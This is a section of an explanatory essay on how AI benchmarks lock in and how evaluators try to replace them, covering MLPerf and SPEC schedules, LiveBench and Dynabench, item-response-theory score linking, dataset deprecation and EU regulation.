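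A researcher who stops reporting benchmark scores may lose publications, while colleagues who continue lose nothing. This is lock-in if most of them would prefer a broader kind of evaluation. Michael and colleagues' survey suggests that many are dissatisfied, but it is harder for them to agree on a replacement than on what is wrong. Before benchmarks, funders were left to judge work by watching for signs that speakers were nervous. Koch and Peterson think the question of whether a monoculture produces better or worse knowledge than traditional science can't be answered.

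The practice is also less uniform than the word "monoculture" implies. Diaz-Rodriguez complains about two dominant kinds of paper, one built around benchmark scores and the other around mathematical proofs in simplified settings. Researchers can therefore still publish proofs without a record score, even if he finds such work too remote from real systems. The field also depends less on any single test than it did. Zachary Lipton told Goldblum and colleagues that one benchmark used to attract hundreds of models, whereas each new general-purpose model is now tested on hundreds of benchmarks.

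Lotfi and colleagues worry more about safety research than about the past. Whether a system is safe, or behaves in line with human values, depends partly on standards that people still dispute, unlike whether a photograph contains a bird. Researchers who compete on an early measure of safety may settle on a definition before anyone has shown that it is the right one. Regulators are also starting to write benchmark practices into their rules, and a legal standard is much harder to revise than a habit among researchers.

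## Attempts to design evaluation that can change

Most fields replace a benchmark only after somebody finds a fault in it and persuades others to switch. Some organisations plan for replacement from the start by retiring tests on a schedule, writing new questions for each round, or converting scores so that old results remain usable after a switch to a new test. Conferences, data repositories and governments can also make rules about which tests people use.

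### Replacing tests on a schedule

MLPerf is a family of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. It belongs to MLCommons, an industry consortium. A group of members plans future tests, writes the rules and publishes results about every six months, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Working Group*.

In the autumn 2025 round of MLPerf Training, MLCommons replaced two tests with newer ones for the same tasks. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, replaced the much older BERT, and the image generator Flux.1 replaced Stable Diffusion v2. Llama 3.1 8B can run on a single machine, so more companies can afford to enter. In June 2026, MLCommons added two more tests (MLCommons, 2026).

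A calendar like this removes much of the uncertainty that Farrell and Saloner described. A chip maker doesn't have to guess whether its rivals will move to a new test, because the consortium has already decided what the next round will contain.

The April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference, which measures how fast systems run trained models, introduced five new models and drew a record 24 organisations, according to *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* by Kanter (2026) of MLCommons. But companies choose which tests to enter. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes the results as only partly comparable, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different models, scenarios and machines. In the June training round, NVIDIA reported that its platform was the only one with results on every test. Even when a consortium introduces a test on time, it may have to wait for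 enough results to make the test useful.

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which tests ordinary processors, changes its tests less often but pushes companies harder to adopt the new ones. It has replaced its processor suite six times since 1989, most recently in May 2026, when CPU 2026 replaced the nine-year-old CPU 2017. SPEC (2026) urged people to use the new suite because the number of companies making server processors had grown so much. The SPEC website gave November 2026 as the retirement date for CPU 2017. Until then, anyone who published a CPU 2017 score had to publish a CPU 2026 score with it, according to Particle.news' *SPEC Releases CPU 2026, an Overhauled Benchmark Suite for Modern CPUs*.

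Voluntary double reporting builds up results on the new test but also keeps the old one in use. SPEC solved this problem by making double reporting compulsory and setting a date for it to end. It also made the switch cheaper. heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years* reports that a licence costs $3,000, but owners of the old version could upgrade for $2,000 until 3 November, and universities pay nothing.

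When ServeTheHome ran the new suite on desktop chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, the chips' relative positions hardly changed from the old suite. Nine years of use had apparently not made the old suite misleading for those chips, although companies may now tune their software for the new one. Speed tests also age more slowly than accuracy tests, because processors can always get faster while accuracy can't exceed 100%. SPEC could therefore wait nine years to replace its suite, which would be far too long for most language model tests.

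SPEC can enforce its rules because companies want their scores in its official database. No organization has that much power over everyone who publishes in an AI research field, though a large conference comes close.

### Writing new questions for each round

LiveBench, a test for language models, keeps its name and leaderboard but changes its questions, so its users get a newer test without having to agree to switch benchmarks. Models can't have memorised questions that didn't exist when they were trained. Wohnig and colleagues say the monthly updates slow the leakage of answers, but object that they depend on one team's willingness to continue. New questions also haven't kept the leading models' scores apart, as the near-tie in Akhtar and colleagues' data showed.

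On Dynabench, an online platform, people try to find questions that the current model gets wrong. Developers then train a better model on these questions, and the cycle repeats. Wohnig and colleagues say the platform's reach was limited because it depended on central infrastructure and on finding enough people to write and label questions.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the longest trials of this method, which ran for 20 rounds. Online workers wrote sentences for a language test in three versions run side by side: one with no model to fool, one with a model that never changed, and one with a model that was updated throughout. They wrote 550 sentences per round for each version. Workers fooled the unchanging model at a fairly constant rate, but fooled the updated model less and less often. That is a sign of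 progress, but it also means that each useful new question takes more work to find. The researchers ended the trial because the models' scores were levelling off.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) offer an explanation for this levelling off in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. They assume that developers can always train a system that is wrong on only a small share ε of its data, and that people can find all of its mistakes. Each new dataset combines, in equal parts, the original data and the mistakes of each earlier system. At the end, the systems vote on each answer.

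Suppose that ε is 1%, so the first system gets 1% of cases wrong. Half of the second system's data consists of those mistakes. With an overall error of 1%, it can repeat at most 2% of them, which is 0.02% of all cases. It can also get up to 2% of the original data wrong. The third system's data has three equal parts, so it can repeat at most 3% of each earlier system's mistakes. That comes to 0.03% of all cases for the first system and 0.06% for the second. The vote goes wrong only when at least two systems do, which happens in at most

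0.02% + 0.03% + 0.06% = 0.11%

of cases. Three rounds have reduced the error from the order of ε to the order of ε².

Further rounds may not help. As the dataset grows, each old mistake makes up a smaller part of it, so later systems can repeat the mistake with little effect on their measured error. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an error of at least ε²/8 remains however many rounds are run. In their simulations on CIFAR-10 and SNLI, the error also stopped falling before it reached zero, even though they had kept only items that a single system could label perfectly.

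Wrong labels do more damage because no system can learn to predict random labels. People therefore keep finding "mistakes" among the mislabelled items, which come to fill much of the dataset. A more elaborate design runs the three-round process three times and combines the results, which reduces the error to the order of ε³ but takes nine rounds of data collection.

This theory is about whether new data lead developers to better systems. It doesn't imply that refreshed questions rank existing systems wrongly, so it counts against Dynabench's method much more than against LiveBench's.

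One-off competitions use each test only once. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should treat a question as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet. Every major language model they had tested contained detailed information about the standard Kaggle test datasets. In a competition, all teams start on a new task at the same time, so nobody needs scores from earlier papers. Sculley and colleagues accept that other people can't repeat the exact test afterwards, and instead propose a repeatable procedure for making new tests.

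Staff at Kaggle, which runs AI competitions, have been frank about what goes wrong in them. In a contest to detect artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct answers, so contestants could work out the answers from the time stamps. In an earthquake contest, some teams found a research paper that described the secret test data. A new test needs careful checking, and a competition leaves little time to find faults before the results count. A competition also can't rank a model released a month after it ends.

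### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Score linking deals directly with comparability. If researchers can convert results on an old test into results on a new one, they lose less by switching. The usual method is item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It gives each system an ability and each test a difficulty on the same scale:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

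A system should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. The slope measures how quickly scores rise with ability. To work backwards from a score, rearrange the formula:

ability − difficulty = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope.

Suppose an old test and a new test both have a slope of 0.1, and the old test has a difficulty of 100. Model A has scores on both tests, but the newer model B has a score only on the new one.

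| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 114 |
| B | Not run | 60% | 126 |

Model A scored 80% on the old test, which puts it at 114, 14 points above that test's difficulty of 100. It scored 30% on the new test, which puts it 8 points below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty must be 122. Model B scored 60% on the new test, which puts it 4 points above that difficulty, at 126. The formula then predicts that B would score about 93% on the old test, although nobody has run B on it.

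The calculation depends on model A, the only system to have taken both tests. If A had memorised some of the old test's answers and would have scored only 70% without them, its ability would be 108, the new test would be easier than it seemed, and B would belong at 121. The error would carry over to every later model that took only the new test. Linking the tests reliably therefore requires many systems that have taken both, with scores that reflect their ability.

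The two tests must also measure the same ability. If the old test covers mathematics and the new one covers programming, a model that is good at mathematics and bad at programming makes the new test look harder than it is, because the formula can't distinguish a harder test from one that measures a different ability.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They linked 38 benchmarks through 179 models, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. To ensure enough overlap, they left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, their scale explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores.

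They also compared the scale with an outside measure, the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long a person would need. The linked scale explained 85% of the variation in this measure, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. The linked scale seems to capture something more general than most of the tests measure separately.

Some results didn't fit the assumption of a single ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had scored well on them yet. A link to a new test is therefore least certain when people are deciding whether to adopt it.

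Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version of the index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index also shows how a test's slope affects its useful life. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but a model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models more sharply, but leading models move through its range sooner. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 took about 14 months, and at that pace leading models would cover the range in about two years on WeirdML and nine months on ARC-AGI.

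Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's past score can move slightly even if nobody has tested it again. The blogger datamager built an alternative that never changes a published score. School exams usually link one year to the next by repeating some questions, but AI developers may train on repeated questions. The alternative uses old models as the fixed points instead, because a finished model doesn't change. Fixed scores keep the record stable, but later evidence can't correct an early mistake. The method also works only while people can still run some of the old models on new tests.

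The Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, also uses item response theory, but only with the company's own evaluations. Its data should be more consistent than Epoch's, which include scores from developers' reports that may come from different set-ups. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index to chart progress over time and the cost of reaching a given level of ability. The company still compares current models with its Intelligence Index, and can now change the contents of that index without losing the long-term trend.

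Linking benchmarks on a common scale keeps saturated ones such as MMLU useful, because they can still help to place older models. There is no good evidence yet that linking has led authors to adopt new tests. An index of general ability would be little help to a reviewer who wants to compare two methods on one narrow task.

### Rules of conferences and repositories

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a track for papers about datasets and benchmarks in 2021. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the track as one of several attempts to give such work more credit. The track gives people a better reason to build a new test, but doesn't require anyone else to use it.

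Nobody seems to have measured whether the track changed which tests researchers use. Koch and colleagues' counts of dataset use stop in 2020, just before the track began. The number of new tests has grown enormously since then, but the rise of language models could explain most of that growth. A stronger rule would be to ask authors who claim the state of the art on an old test to report results on a newer one as well, as SPEC did with its processor scores.

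Repositories, the websites where people download datasets, can warn users when they choose a test. Papers With Code put a warning on its page for Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that its creators had withdrawn over offensive content. But Longjohn and colleagues found no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. Creators often take one down without explaining why or telling people to stop using it.

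A corrected version isn't always enough either. The German Credit dataset, which researchers use to predict whether bank customers will repay loans, dates from 1994. Its documentation mixed up or wrongly described the categories of eight variables. For example, it labelled renters as owners, and owners as people who lived rent-free. The statistician Ulrike Groemping traced the original sources and donated a corrected version to the same repository in 2019. Longjohn and colleagues report that the old version has nonetheless been widely used, though they don't count papers before and after the correction. Switching took almost no effort, so habit, the wish to compare results with earlier papers, or ignorance of the errors must explain much of any continued use.

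San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose a formal process for retiring benchmarks. They list seven reasons to retire one: saturation, contamination, unbalanced data, wrong labels, a task that no longer matters, assumptions that no longer hold, and words or labels whose meaning has changed. These are flexible guidance, without exact thresholds. Someone would assess the benchmark, publish a report with reasons and alternatives, and notify its users. If only part of a benchmark is faulty, that part can be retired on its own. A benchmark's makers could appeal if an outsider decided to retire it.

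They argue that retiring a benchmark should be easier than retiring training data, because evaluators can run existing models on the replacement straight away. Their two examples, both about versions of SWE-bench, are partly fictional, so they can't show whether the process works. OpenAI's withdrawal of support for SWE-bench Verified is better evidence because it followed much the same steps, but Anthropic still reported scores on that benchmark two months later. People may still find a benchmark useful after they learn about its faults.

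### Whether laws could freeze a test

A law that names a benchmark could keep it in use long after it has stopped being informative. Old regulations helped to preserve Britain's small coal wagons in a similar way. The main EU rules for general-purpose AI have so far avoided this problem. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by methods that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't name a test. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training computation exceeds a set threshold, but Article 51 lets the European Commission revise that threshold and add benchmarks as the technology changes.

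The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. It calls for up-to-date evaluations but doesn't require developers to use a particular benchmark. It mentions methods such as question sets, task-based tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

The drawback of this flexibility is that developers keep much of the choice over which tests to use. A company could drop a safety test just when its model begins to get worrying scores, and outsiders might struggle to tell this from a justified replacement. OpenAI published good reasons for revising SWE-bench and for later dropping the revised version, but a safety policy that lets a company change its own tests depends on the company having good reasons.

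San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office publish lists of retired safety tests and give companies a deadline to update their reports. A rule could also name an independent body and require results on that body's current test, much as a customer can ask for results on the latest SPEC suite. The test could then change without a new law, if the body kept it up to date.

### What constant change costs

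Frequent updates to a benchmark make it harder to see progress over time. datamager points out that the top score on the Intelligence Index fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 by the time of GPT-5.6, because Artificial Analysis had added harder tests. A reader who saw only those two scores would conclude that models had got worse.

One of the changes in October 2026 shows how this happens. The index had used CritPt, a set of 70 research problems in physics, and Artificial Analysis removed the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If one of those models had solved 56 of the 70, this change alone would have lowered its score from 80% to 65% (26 of 40). The seven models would keep the same ranking, since each loses the same 30 correct answers, but the gaps between their scores would look 1.75 times as large.

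Publishers can reduce confusion about a revised benchmark by running the same models on both versions. When Artificial Analysis revised its AA-Omniscience test, it reported that models scored an average of 2 points lower on the new version, which lets readers adjust for the difference. Scales that link different tests allow comparisons over longer periods and can reveal changes that short-lived tests would hide. Using such a scale, Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress became almost twice as fast from April 2024. However, their method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulations that had none.

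Constant change also gives more power to whoever chooses the questions. Wohnig and colleagues warn that with private tests, one organisation controls access, updates and scoring. They propose PeerBench, a platform that a network of reviewers would run instead of one company. Each round, it would replace a fixed share of its secret questions and publish the retired ones. Reviewers could then check the retired questions for mistakes, while the questions that stayed would link one round to the next. PeerBench is only a prototype, and as with any new ranking, developers would have little reason to submit models until readers cared about the results.
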